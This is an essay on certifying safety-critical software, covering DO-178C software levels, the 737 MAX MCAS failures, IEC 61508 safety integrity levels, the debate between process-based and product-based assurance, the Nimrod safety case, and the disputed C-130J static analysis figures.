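The software level comes from the safety assessment too. If the engineers assign Level D to software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the developer can comply fully by meeting 26 objectives when 71 were needed. Holloway and Graydon also warn that adopting DO-178C alone would badly serve industries in which software developers write their own requirements. They question whether even aviation can keep safety assessment and software development separate as software performs more of an aircraft's functions.

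### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which Boeing had added to change how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the airflow. If a sensor reported too steep an angle while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this and the reading stayed high, MCAS did it again. On both flights the sensor gave false readings.

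In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the stabiliser's movement, and tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator. But it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots faced a much more confusing situation than the one Boeing had tested.

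Indonesia's accident investigators published their final report the following month. One contributing factor they listed was MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, which made it vulnerable to a false reading. The rule against single failures applies to catastrophic conditions. If Boeing had classified unintended activation as catastrophic, the rule would have excluded a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

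MCAS did what it was designed to do at the angle the sensor reported. A reviewer could have found that the code fully matched its requirements. The first three steps of the Level D argument could all have been true of MCAS while the fourth was false, because the requirements left out what was needed for safety. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by changing its requirements, so that it now compares two sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event.

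The aircraft also contained software that fell short of its requirements. An alert that should have told pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing alert as a contributing factor because it might have helped maintenance staff find the faulty sensor. However, the alert did not control MCAS, and correcting it would have left MCAS relying on one sensor.

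### Objectives without agreed reasons

The smaller steps of the argument have a different weakness. Holloway and Graydon often found no explanation in DO-178C or its supporting documents of why a group of objectives was enough to support its conclusion. They had promised not to speculate, so in those cases they could write only that meeting the objectives is sufficient for the level.

At Level D, three properties of the high-level requirements are enough to show that they satisfactorily refine the system requirements. At Level C, the developer must also show that the high-level requirements are verifiable, conform to the project's standards, and have accurate algorithms. It isn't obvious why Level C adds these if the first three are enough. Holloway and Graydon think the answer depends on the project's details and on how much confidence it needs, which may be why the FAA approves software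 only for specific products.

The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a comprehensive rationale. According to Holloway and Graydon, its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed very little about why, and even less about why objectives were assigned to particular levels. The published explanation of the Level C test coverage criterion is just that the committee "deemed" it satisfactory. The explanation for Level A is fuller. The committee wanted developers to explore every logical expression completely, recognised that this was impractical, and settled on a compromise drawn from three aircraft programmes.

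People can agree on a useful precaution for different reasons, and experience may be a better guide here than theory. The missing reasons matter more when a developer proposes an alternative, because the developer must show that it satisfies the intent of the objective, and usually nobody has written that intent down. Rushby finds three plausible purposes for MC/DC: making testing thorough, forcing developers to write requirements nearly as detailed as the code, and exposing code that no requirement calls for. A replacement that tested just as thoroughly could lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing.

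The lack of reasons also makes it harder to judge when past success predicts future success. If nobody knows which objectives prevented failures, it is uncertain whether the same objectives will work on a new kind of software. Graydon and Holloway argue in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work at all, despite aviation's good record.

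### The Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA brought together specialists from industry and government for a workshop that led to three "Overarching Properties". These express what the many existing objectives are supposed to achieve. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the agreed text, which amounts to this:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do correctly and completely captures what its stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and the regulations require.
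- Correctness: the product does what the record describes, under the operating conditions that people can foresee.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record doesn't call for has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that undermines the safety assessment.

DO-178C is mostly about correctness and assumes much of what the intent property now makes explicit. The innocuity property covers the possibility that software meets all its requirements but also does something harmful.

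Holloway explains the idea with an imaginary oracle named Quinn who is never wrong. If Quinn confirmed that a product had all three properties, an official could approve it without knowing how the developer built it. Real officials have no such oracle, so they still need evidence about the development process, which they use to judge whether the product has the properties.

This reasoning also assumes that the three properties are enough to justify approval, which Holloway says nobody has yet demonstrated conclusively. It further assumes that the stakeholders know enough to say what they need and that the safety assessment is somebody else's job. These last two assumptions limit how much the properties could have helped with the 737 MAX. MCAS arguably lacked intent, since its requirements let one faulty sensor cause a catastrophe, which the regulations did not allow. But a reviewer who accepted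 Boeing's classification of the hazard might well have concluded that MCAS had intent.

The group that developed the properties spent most of 2017 and 2018 looking for criteria a reviewer could use to judge whether a product had them. Case studies exposed deficiencies in the criteria, and the group chose instead to require an explicit argument for each product. Daw and Holloway defend this choice in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. They think checklists work well for mature technology, where people agree on the objectives, but that with new technology the developer has to propose and justify the objectives.

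Daw and Holloway say that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully, and list 14 case studies, including some of drones, code generators and machine-learning systems. The case studies show that engineers can write the arguments, but they are weaker evidence that the arguments lead to safe products. Several are retrospective or use demonstration systems, and Daw or Holloway took part in several.

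People can also disagree about what counts as success. One of the studies concerned a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery's health. Daw and Holloway report that its developers could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they couldn't establish that their data represented the conditions the network would face. The developers are more positive. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) say that their earlier work on a low-criticality system of this kind showed the approach to be viable and sufficiently considered all the safety risks.

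The properties were not an official route to approval when Paul and colleagues published their FAA-sponsored report in July 2026. The report is not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were considering the properties as the basis for an alternative to existing guidance, for software such as neural networks that the guidance can't adequately cover. They also assumed that developers would keep using existing standards, such as DO-178C, for the conventional parts of an aircraft.

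The new report's example is a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Paul and colleagues treat it as Level A, meaning a wrong output could be catastrophic. They accept that any such network will sometimes be wrong about an image it hasn't seen before, and that it can't detect the error itself. Their design therefore uses three camera systems and requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

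This puts a safety requirement outside the component that might fail. A developer looking only at whether the network is correct would be unlikely to put it there. The requirement would not help if all three networks made the same error about the runway, because their outputs would then agree. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that difficult questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate their arguments. One is how to test whether a dataset represents the conditions an aircraft will meet, a problem Daw and Holloway also identified in the battery monitor.

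## Should assurance rest on the process or on the product?

An assessor deciding whether to approve safety-critical software can examine how the developer made it or examine the software itself. Almost everyone in this debate relies on both kinds of evidence. DO-178C calls for test results as well as plans and reviews, and its critics still want to know who ran the tests. They disagree about which kind the safety argument should mainly depend on. Assurance rests on process if the assessor concludes that the software is safe because its developer followed the right standard, and on the product if the assessor concludes this because tests and analysis show that its dangerous failures are absent, rare or contained.

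### Safety integrity levels and the inductive gap

Much of the debate concerns IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that many industries use or adapt. Its safety integrity level, or SIL, is the counterpart to the DO-178C software level. Engineers assign a SIL to each safety function based on how much the function has to reduce a risk.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in continuous use | Chance of failing when needed, for a function used only occasionally |
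|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

For hardware that corrodes or wears out, engineers can estimate failure rates from experience with similar parts. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, and engineers have much less past experience to draw on when the program is new. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) states that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. A SIL 4 function in continuous use needs a rate at least ten thousand times lower than 10⁻⁴ per hour.

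IEC 61508 mostly recommends development techniques, with more rigour at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers explains that software earns a non-numerical grade, its "systematic capability", and that a developer who has used more of the listed techniques can claim a higher grade. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

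The term "safety integrity level" (SIL) can refer to how a safety function should behave or to a set of development methods. *Software SILs*, an article in the SCSC Newsletter, traces the idea to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which wanted an alternative to probabilities because people thought they could not treat software failures probabilistically. The levels had both meanings from the start, and IEC 61508 later attached failure-rate targets to them. A supplier who says "this software is SIL 3" may have evidence only that its programmers used the SIL 3 methods, while the customer hears a claim about how often the software fails.

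Habli and colleagues call the distance between these two claims an "inductive gap". In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion probable rather than certain, and nearly all safety arguments are inductive. The gap is unusually large here because nothing in the list of methods explains why software built with the SIL 3 methods should fail a tenth as often as software built with the SIL 2 methods. The safety engineer Felix Redmill, whom they quote, thought the choice of methods for each level came from "value judgements". DO-178B warned safety assessors not to treat a software level as a failure rate.

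The argument also switches between how often the software fails and how confident we should be in it, and compliance affects only our confidence. Being 99 percent sure that a program contains no dangerous fault is different from knowing that it fails once in every hundred uses. Habli and colleagues think confidence can stand in for a measured failure rate, but only if the developer justifies why that confidence is enough for the required rate.

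### The case for examining the product

In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, McDermid (2001) asked whether risk could be shown to vary with the level. He concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he accepted that his assessment was not conclusive. There are reasons to expect the field data to be poor. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly point out in *Software Safety Arguments* that software's part in an accident is hard to detect, that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and that the required failure rates are extremely low. A developer can therefore follow the process for a level and put the software into service without anyone learning whether it achieved the target rate.

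One proposal starts from the ways software could contribute to a hazard. For each one, the developer argues that it can't happen, that it is rare enough, or that something will detect and handle it. Suppose an aircraft's software might lower the undercarriage too late. The developer could calculate the longest time the relevant code can take to run, then show that the computer always schedules it early enough and that its inputs arrive on time. This argument doesn't depend on how the code was written, so it can also apply to old or off-the-shelf software whose developers never followed a safety standard.

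Weaver and colleagues would ask for at least two independent items of evidence for every safety-critical goal, rather than use levels. Testing and static analysis are independent in principle, because only testing involves running the program, but they aren't independent if both rely on the same mistaken diagram of the program's structure.

This rule is simpler than a table of techniques and more closely connected to the hazard. But it also has an inductive gap, since nobody had shown that two independent items of evidence correspond to any particular failure rate. Weaver and colleagues said that their framework still needed validating. McDermid also conceded that neither approach readily shows when software risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Showing this seems to require knowing how much risk one more technique would remove, which we usually don't know for either a review or a test.

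*On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) draws on how other engineers certify their products. The American standard for baby walkers includes one test of the force needed to tip a walker that has stopped against an obstacle, and another that simulates a child leaning over the side. Regulators are very unlikely to inspect the manufacturer's development process. Wassyng and colleagues find it strange that regulators test a baby walker against a standard for baby walkers but judge a pacemaker against generic standards for software processes.

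They compare certification based on process to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. They argue that a good process supports a statistical expectation about everything a company makes, but not enough confidence in one particular product. An assessor can use a developer's record to judge what to expect of its next program, but not to determine whether that program has a fatal bug.

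This seems right about how much a good record can establish, but the contrast is too sharp. Tests usually cover only a sample of the situations a program will meet, so they also support an expectation rather than a guarantee. The better reason to prefer tests is that they examine the program itself. The more a new program differs from the developer's earlier ones, the less we can learn from the developer's record, and people most want assurance when a system is new.

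Wassyng and colleagues accept that product tests have limits. Early stability tests for baby walkers could not show whether a child would fall down unprotected stairs, so dynamic tests were needed. Canada eventually banned walkers. By then the product standard had made regulators confident that manufacturers were building walkers properly, which suggested that the fault lay in the idea of a baby walker. The corresponding fault in software would be a program that passes every test of a bad requirement.

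A committee of the US National Academies took a similar position in *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007). It wanted developers to state explicitly which properties their software would have and under what conditions, and support those claims with evidence, usually from both testing and analysis. The committee left the choice of methods to experts. It still expected the argument to rely on process in places, for example to show that the deployed software was the version the developer had tested.

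### The case for relying on the process

Programs are much harder to test than baby walkers because their behavior isn't continuous. If a walker stays upright with a 10-kilogram child and with a 12-kilogram child, it will almost certainly stay upright with an 11-kilogram one. But a program may handle inputs of 10 and 12 correctly and crash on 11 because a programmer wrote a faulty special case for that value. Wassyng and colleagues cite this lack of continuity as one reason software engineers turned to process. They also admit that the profession has no agreed measurements of a program's dependability.

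An assessor who can't measure the product may do better with a standard than with a developer's improvised argument. In his 2011 account of aircraft certification, Rushby credited the standards-based approach with preserving accumulated experience and securing a dependable minimum. An engineer writing a safety case from scratch has to remember steps such as checking the compiler's output or controlling who can change the requirements. A standard includes such steps because people learned on earlier projects that they were needed. Even Kelly, a leading advocate of assurance cases, criticises people who ignore this body of knowledge when writing them (*Software Certification*, 2014).

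Standards might also work in ways that have little to do with their technical content. Graydon and Holloway collected several possibilities at a workshop they organised in 2014. A standard may keep out organisations that lack the skill or patience to comply. Developers may learn good habits by following it, and certifiers may use it as a reason to refuse approval until a company adopts a safer design. Some people at the workshop thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software even without being required to follow a standard. If so, a standard could make an industry safer mainly through its effect on the weaker teams.

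None of these mechanisms requires every objective in the standard to prevent failures. This makes them plausible, but it also makes a good safety record hard to interpret. Graydon and Holloway point out that developers' care might explain both their compliance with standards and the safety of their systems. If so, an industry without such careful developers could adopt the standard and produce the required paperwork without building safe systems.

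Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) distinguishes rules that prescribe a technology, rules that prescribe a result, and rules that require a company to analyse and manage its own risks. Technology rules work best when companies are alike enough for one solution to suit them all. Rules about results work best when the regulator can measure results cheaply. Management rules become attractive when companies differ and results are hard to measure. In food safety, one of the paper's examples, inspectors can't test every sausage for bacteria and no single layout suits every factory, so regulators require each factory to identify where contamination could occur and monitor those points.

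Safety-critical software fits these conditions quite well. The programs differ enormously, and the regulator can't wait for a billion flight hours before approving one. But Coglianese and Lazer were asking what a regulator should require, not what anyone may conclude once a company has complied. Requiring good management could be the best policy available and still leave the regulator unsure whether a given product is safe. A company can write an excellent plan and change nothing on the factory floor, and the difficulty of measuring results, which favours a management rule, also makes it hard to tell whether the rule is working.

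The best arguments for process standards support having them, but they do much less to support a safety case whose top claim is that the developer followed one. A slide presentation, *5 Criteria for Credibility*, makes a related distinction. It treats process arguments as "delegation", acceptable for consumers of software but not for its producers. A buyer often has little choice but to trust the developer's methods, whereas the developer can examine the program.

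### Attaching process evidence to product evidence

Habli and colleagues resolve much of the dispute by using process arguments only to show that particular items of evidence are trustworthy. They reject the broader argument that software meets the SIL 3 failure rate because its developer used the methods for SIL 3. They base their safety case on the software's behaviour instead, and give each item of evidence its own process argument.

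In their example, a developer presents the results of black-box testing, in which testers check a program's outputs without looking at its code. The results are about the product, but to trust them, a reviewer needs to know whether the testers were competent and independent of the designers, whether they generated and ran the test cases systematically, and whether each safety requirement can be traced to the tests that cover it. The tests must also have been run on the final code and the computer it will use in service.

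Mathematical proof needs the same kind of support. A proof may be about a model that doesn't match the running program, or the software that checked it may contain a bug. A reviewer would therefore want evidence about the proof tool and the people who built the model. That evidence would have little bearing on a black-box test.

Weaver and colleagues distinguish three roles for evidence. A test result is "direct" evidence, because it bears on the safety goal itself. Evidence about competence or version control is "backing", which shows that the direct evidence is soundly based. "Reinforcement" is product evidence, such as a history of safe service, that helps extend a result to a more demanding target. Backing can't replace direct evidence, because the skill of testers who haven't run any tests gives us no reason to believe that the software works.

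This arrangement also gives a reason to ask for more rigour in some places than others. Under a prescriptive standard, the software's level determines how carefully the developer must do each task. Habli and colleagues instead base this on how much the argument relies on the resulting evidence. If one test is the main reason to believe that a missile won't launch early, the developer should take great care over that test, and less over a routine review that only repeats what other evidence has established.

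Habli and colleagues' missile example shows that the developer can also narrow the gap through design. The probability of an early launch had to be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the design used two different software components to guard against it. If that limit applied to a single flight, and the missile could launch early only if both components failed independently, each could fail with a probability of √(2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 1 in 7,000. That is far easier to support than 1 in 50 million. But two teams can make the same mistake, so the true allowance for each component is smaller and hard to calculate. Habli and colleagues don't give a figure for it, and say only that each component has a less demanding target than the pair and that the argument fails if the developer can't defend the diversity between them.

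British nuclear practice already combines evidence about the process with evidence about the product. The regulator's principles call for "production excellence", which covers how the supplier developed and tested the system, and for "confidence-building" by people independent of the supplier. In *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, Guerra and Sheridan (2014) draw on their experience of assessing modest-integrity systems for the nuclear industry at the consultancy Adelard. They discuss an old off-the-shelf instrument whose manufacturer worked in a disciplined way but has lost the development records. Static analysis, black-box tests and years of field experience may make up for the loss.

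The second instrument came from a haphazard process in which nobody kept track of versions. Its tests and analysis may look just as good, but the assessor can't tell whether they apply to the version the plant is about to install. Guerra and Sheridan conclude that even a product-based assessment needs some understanding of the development process and confidence in the manufacturer's version control. Their examples are composites of real assessments, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't show how often either approach catches a dangerous instrument.

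Wassyng and colleagues describe a real case at Canada's Darlington nuclear station. In 1988 regulators were struggling to decide whether to license the station's new software-controlled shutdown systems. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, they asked for mathematical proofs of correctness, and the utility eventually delivered more than twenty large binders. The regulators granted the licence but ordered a complete redesign to make the software easier to maintain. For the redesign, the utility agreed with the regulator in advance on what evidence it would deliver, then built its development process to produce that evidence. Licensing went remarkably smoothly the second time. The developers had chosen a process for the product evidence it would generate, though the case doesn't show that the new software was safer.

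Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared the two approaches in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013) by working out how a developer could justify the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes, first with an assurance case and then by following prescriptive guidelines. They found a role for both. Much of the evidence that the guidelines call for is useful in an assurance case. Developers use the assurance case to explain why that evidence supports the safety claims, and they need to give this explanation even when they follow a prescriptive standard.

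This comparison makes it more plausible that a company can restructure its argument and keep most of its existing evidence. It isn't a neutral trial, because it was done on paper by four researchers who had helped to develop the assurance-case approach. It also didn't measure whether reviewers find more dangerous faults when given an assurance case than when given a compliance report.

### Rewriting a claim about a fuel tank

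Suppose a fuel depot fills a large petrol tank from a pipeline. If the operators fail to stop in time, an automatic system should close the inlet valve before the tank overflows. The supplier's safety case has the top claim "the shutoff software was developed to SIL 2". An auditor could check this, but somebody living next to the depot wants to know how likely it is that petrol will pour out of the tank. (The figures below are all invented.)

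The supplier and the depot should begin with that outcome. Suppose they decide that the tank must overflow no more than once in a thousand years on average, and records from similar depots show that operators miss the normal stopping point about once in ten years. The shutoff can then fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overflows a year. If they allot half of that failure rate to the sensor and valve and half to the software, the software can fail at most once in every 200 times.

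Next, they specify that the software must signal the valve to close within five seconds of the sensor reporting that the petrol has reached a marked height. A separate calculation has to show that the tank has enough room above the mark for the petrol that flows in while the valve is closing, because otherwise the tank could overflow even if the software works perfectly.

The supplier can then test the software on 600 simulated fillings, chosen at random to resemble the ones in which the real system would have to act. A program that failed one demand in 200 would have only a 0.995⁶⁰⁰ chance, or about 5 percent, of passing them all. Passing all 600 is therefore fairly good evidence that the software meets its target, as long as the test result can be trusted. Each of the process claims below addresses a different reason to doubt that result.

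| Process claim | Evidence for it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The depot installed the version that the supplier tested | Matching version records and a check of the installed file | The result is about another program |
| The simulated fillings resemble real emergencies | Pump and sensor records, reviewed by someone outside the design team | The program may fail in conditions that the tests left out |
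| The test equipment notices failures | Trials in which it caught deliberately broken versions | Some of the 600 passes may be undetected failures |
| The team reported every run | Automatic logs, checked by an independent witness | The team may have discarded the runs that went badly |

If the program had failed on run 300, the supplier would have needed to restart the count after fixing the fault, because the changed program is a new one. The test plan should include this rule, and a record that the team followed it is also process evidence.

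The new top claim is that the tank will overflow less than once in a thousand years. It depends on the claim that the software fails at most once in 200 demands, and on claims about the sensor, the valve, the space in the tank and how often the operators make a mistake. The test result supports the software claim, and the process evidence supports the test result. Much of that process evidence may come from the same SIL 2 records as before. The SIL 2 methods also give some reason to hope that the program has few of the faults that random tests miss, but the safety case does not treat them as proof of a failure rate.

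An overflow would now count heavily against the supplier, because this tank would have only about a 1 percent chance of overflowing in its first ten years if the top claim were true.

The example works because one failure in 200 demands is a modest target. Nobody can run enough tests to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A developer who needs such a rate can still make the outcome the top-level claim, but then has to admit that the evidence supports a judgement, and explain how confident they are in it.

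### The Nimrod safety case

People can put an outcome claim at the top of a safety case without defending it honestly. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet's recent safety case had claimed that the aircraft was acceptably safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case for a Ministry of Defence team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and thought that competent work would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway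 because it had been flying for more than thirty years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the job was finished.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself encourages this kind of failure. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Engineers whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. She would rather have them search for ways it could be unsafe. Alan Wassyng has similar worries about safety cases, although he is enthusiastic about product evidence.

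If the method reliably leads people to write bad safety cases, the problem lies with the method and not just with the Nimrod safety case. But a claim about process would have done no better here. BAE and the Ministry could have met a requirement to produce a safety case, hold meetings about it and obtain an adviser's signature, and the aircraft would have been just as dangerous. "This aircraft has a safety case" is itself a process-compliance claim, and the people responsible for the Nimrod seem to have treated it as enough. The claim that the aircraft was safe at least made the unresolved hazards relevant, and a reader who counted them would have seen that the argument lacked most of its support.

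Developers can also organise the work to resist the bias. Weaver and colleagues propose arguments that start from hazards, so engineers have to ask how the software could contribute to an accident before claiming that it won't. A standard for a particular product, like the one for baby walkers, fixes some of the tests before the developer has a result to defend. Habli and colleagues want certifiers to look for fallacies and evidence against the claim, rather than just audit compliance.

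These measures depend on reviewers doing their job. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the safety case without checking it properly. He still recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. He wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and written as far as possible by the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

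## Does compliant development lead to fewer failures?

A safety case that relies on compliance needs evidence that compliance makes software fail less often. Critics of DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, cite an inspection of a military transport's software that seemed to show Level A code was no better than Level B code. Defenders point to decades of airline flying with very few accidents blamed on software.

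### Counting anomalies in the C-130J

In the 1990s Lockheed gave the Hercules transport aircraft new engines and electronics and called the new version the C-130J. The UK Ministry of Defence was buying it and wanted an independent check of its safety-critical software by static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. An analyst might look for places where the code could read a variable before it has been set, or work out what a section of code does for every possible input and compare that with the specification.

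*Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) describes experience with this method on military aircraft. In 2003, Andy German, of the defence company QinetiQ, published an article based on the paper in CrossTalk, a defence software magazine. The systems included flight controls, engine controls, anti-icing and brakes, and ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. German names the C-130J only in his references, so some of his figures may come from other aircraft.

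He reported the number of "anomalies" per thousand lines of code:

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | not given | 20 | not given |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Lucol | not given | 12.5 | not given |
| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

SPARK is a restricted version of Ada with annotations that let a tool check the code against its specification. The best figures for C and Ada come from automatically generated code.

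German put the share of anomalies with safety implications at about 1 percent. He found no significant difference between Level A and Level B code, and both contained surprising amounts of "dead" code, which can never run. Since only Level A requires MC/DC testing, he concluded that even very extensive testing leaves problems that static analysis can find.

German doesn't say how many programs he compared at each level or what statistical test he used. This matters because a comparison can easily miss a real difference in the few anomalies that affect safety. Suppose there were 50,000 lines at each level, and Level B code had 25 anomalies per thousand lines. Of these 1,250 anomalies, 12 or 13 would affect safety. If Level A code had 30 percent fewer of these safety-related anomalies, the analysts would expect to find about nine. Counts this small often differ by three or four by chance.

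*SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which supplied the SPARK tools, gives SPARK code a tenth of the error rate of Ada, and Ada a tenth of the error rate of C. German's averages show smaller gaps. Ada had about six times as many anomalies as SPARK, and C had from about as many as Ada to nearly seven times as many. His figures show a tenfold gap between C and Ada only for the worst program in each language. The brochure credits its results to Aerosystems International, one of the firms that did the analysis, so it may use different counts.

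The brochure also states that static analysis found significant safety-critical errors in code that had already been through Level A certification. This would be the most damaging finding for DO-178B, but German's article does not contain it.

### Had anyone tested the code?

In November 2019 the software engineer Martyn Thomas cited the analysis on a mailing list for safety engineers as evidence that code can contain very many defects even after MC/DC testing. Dewi Daniels, who had led one of the analysis teams at Lloyd's Register, disagreed. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), he explained that time pressure had forced the teams to analyse the code before anyone had tested it. The teams had also reported everything they found, in about seven categories, from potentially catastrophic faults to spelling mistakes in documents.

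Daniels had analysed the C program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, the worst figure in German's table. Its design didn't match its requirements, and its code didn't match its design. He heard later that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The certification process kept the program off the aircraft, because the engineer responsible for checking compliance rejected it and Lockheed replaced it with another supplier's.

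Roderick Chapman, who had been involved in the SPARK work at Lockheed, replied in *Thorough Test Suite?* (Chapman, 2019). He asked whether all the code was untested or only the part that Lloyd's Register examined, and whether this was the same Level A and Level B code that German had compared. Daniels answered that Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems had each analysed about half the software, all of it Level A or B. He said that some of it might have completed DO-178B verification, but most had not. He didn't say which programs German had compared, and German had not replied when Daniels tried to contact him. Martyn Thomas wrote that the article had misled him, and asked whether the magazine should withdraw it.

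The sources conflict about when the analysis took place. The Praxis brochure says Aerosystems did the work after the aircraft was certified, but Daniels remembers the analysis running alongside development in about 1996. *Use of Static Code Analysis to Support the Safety Certification* (Granville and Harrison, 1998) described the project's lessons before the Ministry had received its first aircraft. That fits Daniels's account better, though some analysis may have continued afterwards. Daniels was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and he works in software safety himself. But he was there, and his account explains why the rates were so high.

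Level A adds only more testing and more independent checking to what Level B requires. If most of the code had not yet been tested when the two levels were compared, the comparison shows almost nothing about the value of Level A.

The claim about errors in certified Level A code could still be true of some programs, since Daniels allows that some may have completed verification. Even one such error would show that compliance doesn't guarantee safe software, though not how often compliant software is unsafe, and the brochure gives no number.

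The evidence for differences between languages is stronger. Daniels accepts that the SPARK program had a lower rate than the average Ada program, that Ada did better than C, and that automatically generated code did better than handwritten code. But there was only one SPARK program, and *Thorough Test Suite?* (Ellims, 2019) points out that its programmers may have been better. Lockheed had also specified that program unusually precisely, with tables giving the required output for each combination of inputs. Nobody can tell from these data how much of the low rate was due to the language.

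The range of the results may be more informative than the averages. According to Daniels, the best and worst programs were both for the C-130J and both meant for Level A or B, yet the worst had 125 times as many anomalies per line as the best. Aiming for a high software level evidently did little to ensure good code at that stage. If DO-178B made the finished aircraft safer, it must have done so largely through later checks, including the decision to reject the worst program. Measuring that effect would have required inspecting the same programs again after approval.

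### What counts as a software failure?

Supporters of DO-178B can draw on much more experience than that of one aircraft. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He also credited software with preventing crashes. Systems that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground have largely ended accidents in which a disoriented crew flies a sound aircraft into a hillside. Such accidents used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

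Rushby did know of one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. Some of the flaws were so bad that he wondered how the programs had passed DO-178B. In one incident, false signals from the thrust reversers made an aircraft retract its leading-edge slats during takeoff. These slats help the wings produce lift at low speed.

In October 2008, for example, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down suddenly off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a faulty unit had sent brief false readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The flight control software was supposed to filter out such readings, but its method did not work when they arrived at a particular interval.

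Whether the record contains a software-caused crash depends on what counts as one. Rushby mentions that investigators partly attributed the 1997 crash of a Korean Air jet in Guam to a misconfigured database on the ground. That crash counts only if "software" includes more than the code on the aircraft. He also observes that poor design sometimes leads crews to misunderstand what their automation is doing, and that certifiers don't consider this when approving the software. Such an accident may be recorded as pilot error.

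The largest dispute is over whether faulty requirements count as software errors. Rushby reported that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, MCAS likewise carried out requirements that were unsafe. The 2011 statement is no longer true if a faulty software requirement counts as a software error, though it can still be defended if only faulty code counts. Rushby had also limited his praise to airlines and airspace run to North American and Western European standards, but excluding the crashes because they happened off Indonesia and in Ethiopia would be a weak defence, since the same software was flying in America.

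In a talk, Rushby (2016) distinguished more explicitly between implementation and requirements, saying that no aircraft incidents had resulted from how programmers implemented the software, but several had resulted from faults in its requirements. This claim is stricter than the earlier one because it covers incidents as well as crashes, but more lenient because it excludes faults in requirements.

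Approved aircraft can contain implementation faults too. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to restart the Boeing 787's electrical system periodically, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and all the generators could then shut down together. A counter that adds one every hundredth of a second passes 2³¹ after about 248.6 days, so a programmer seems to have misjudged how large the number could get. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory, and it never caused an incident.

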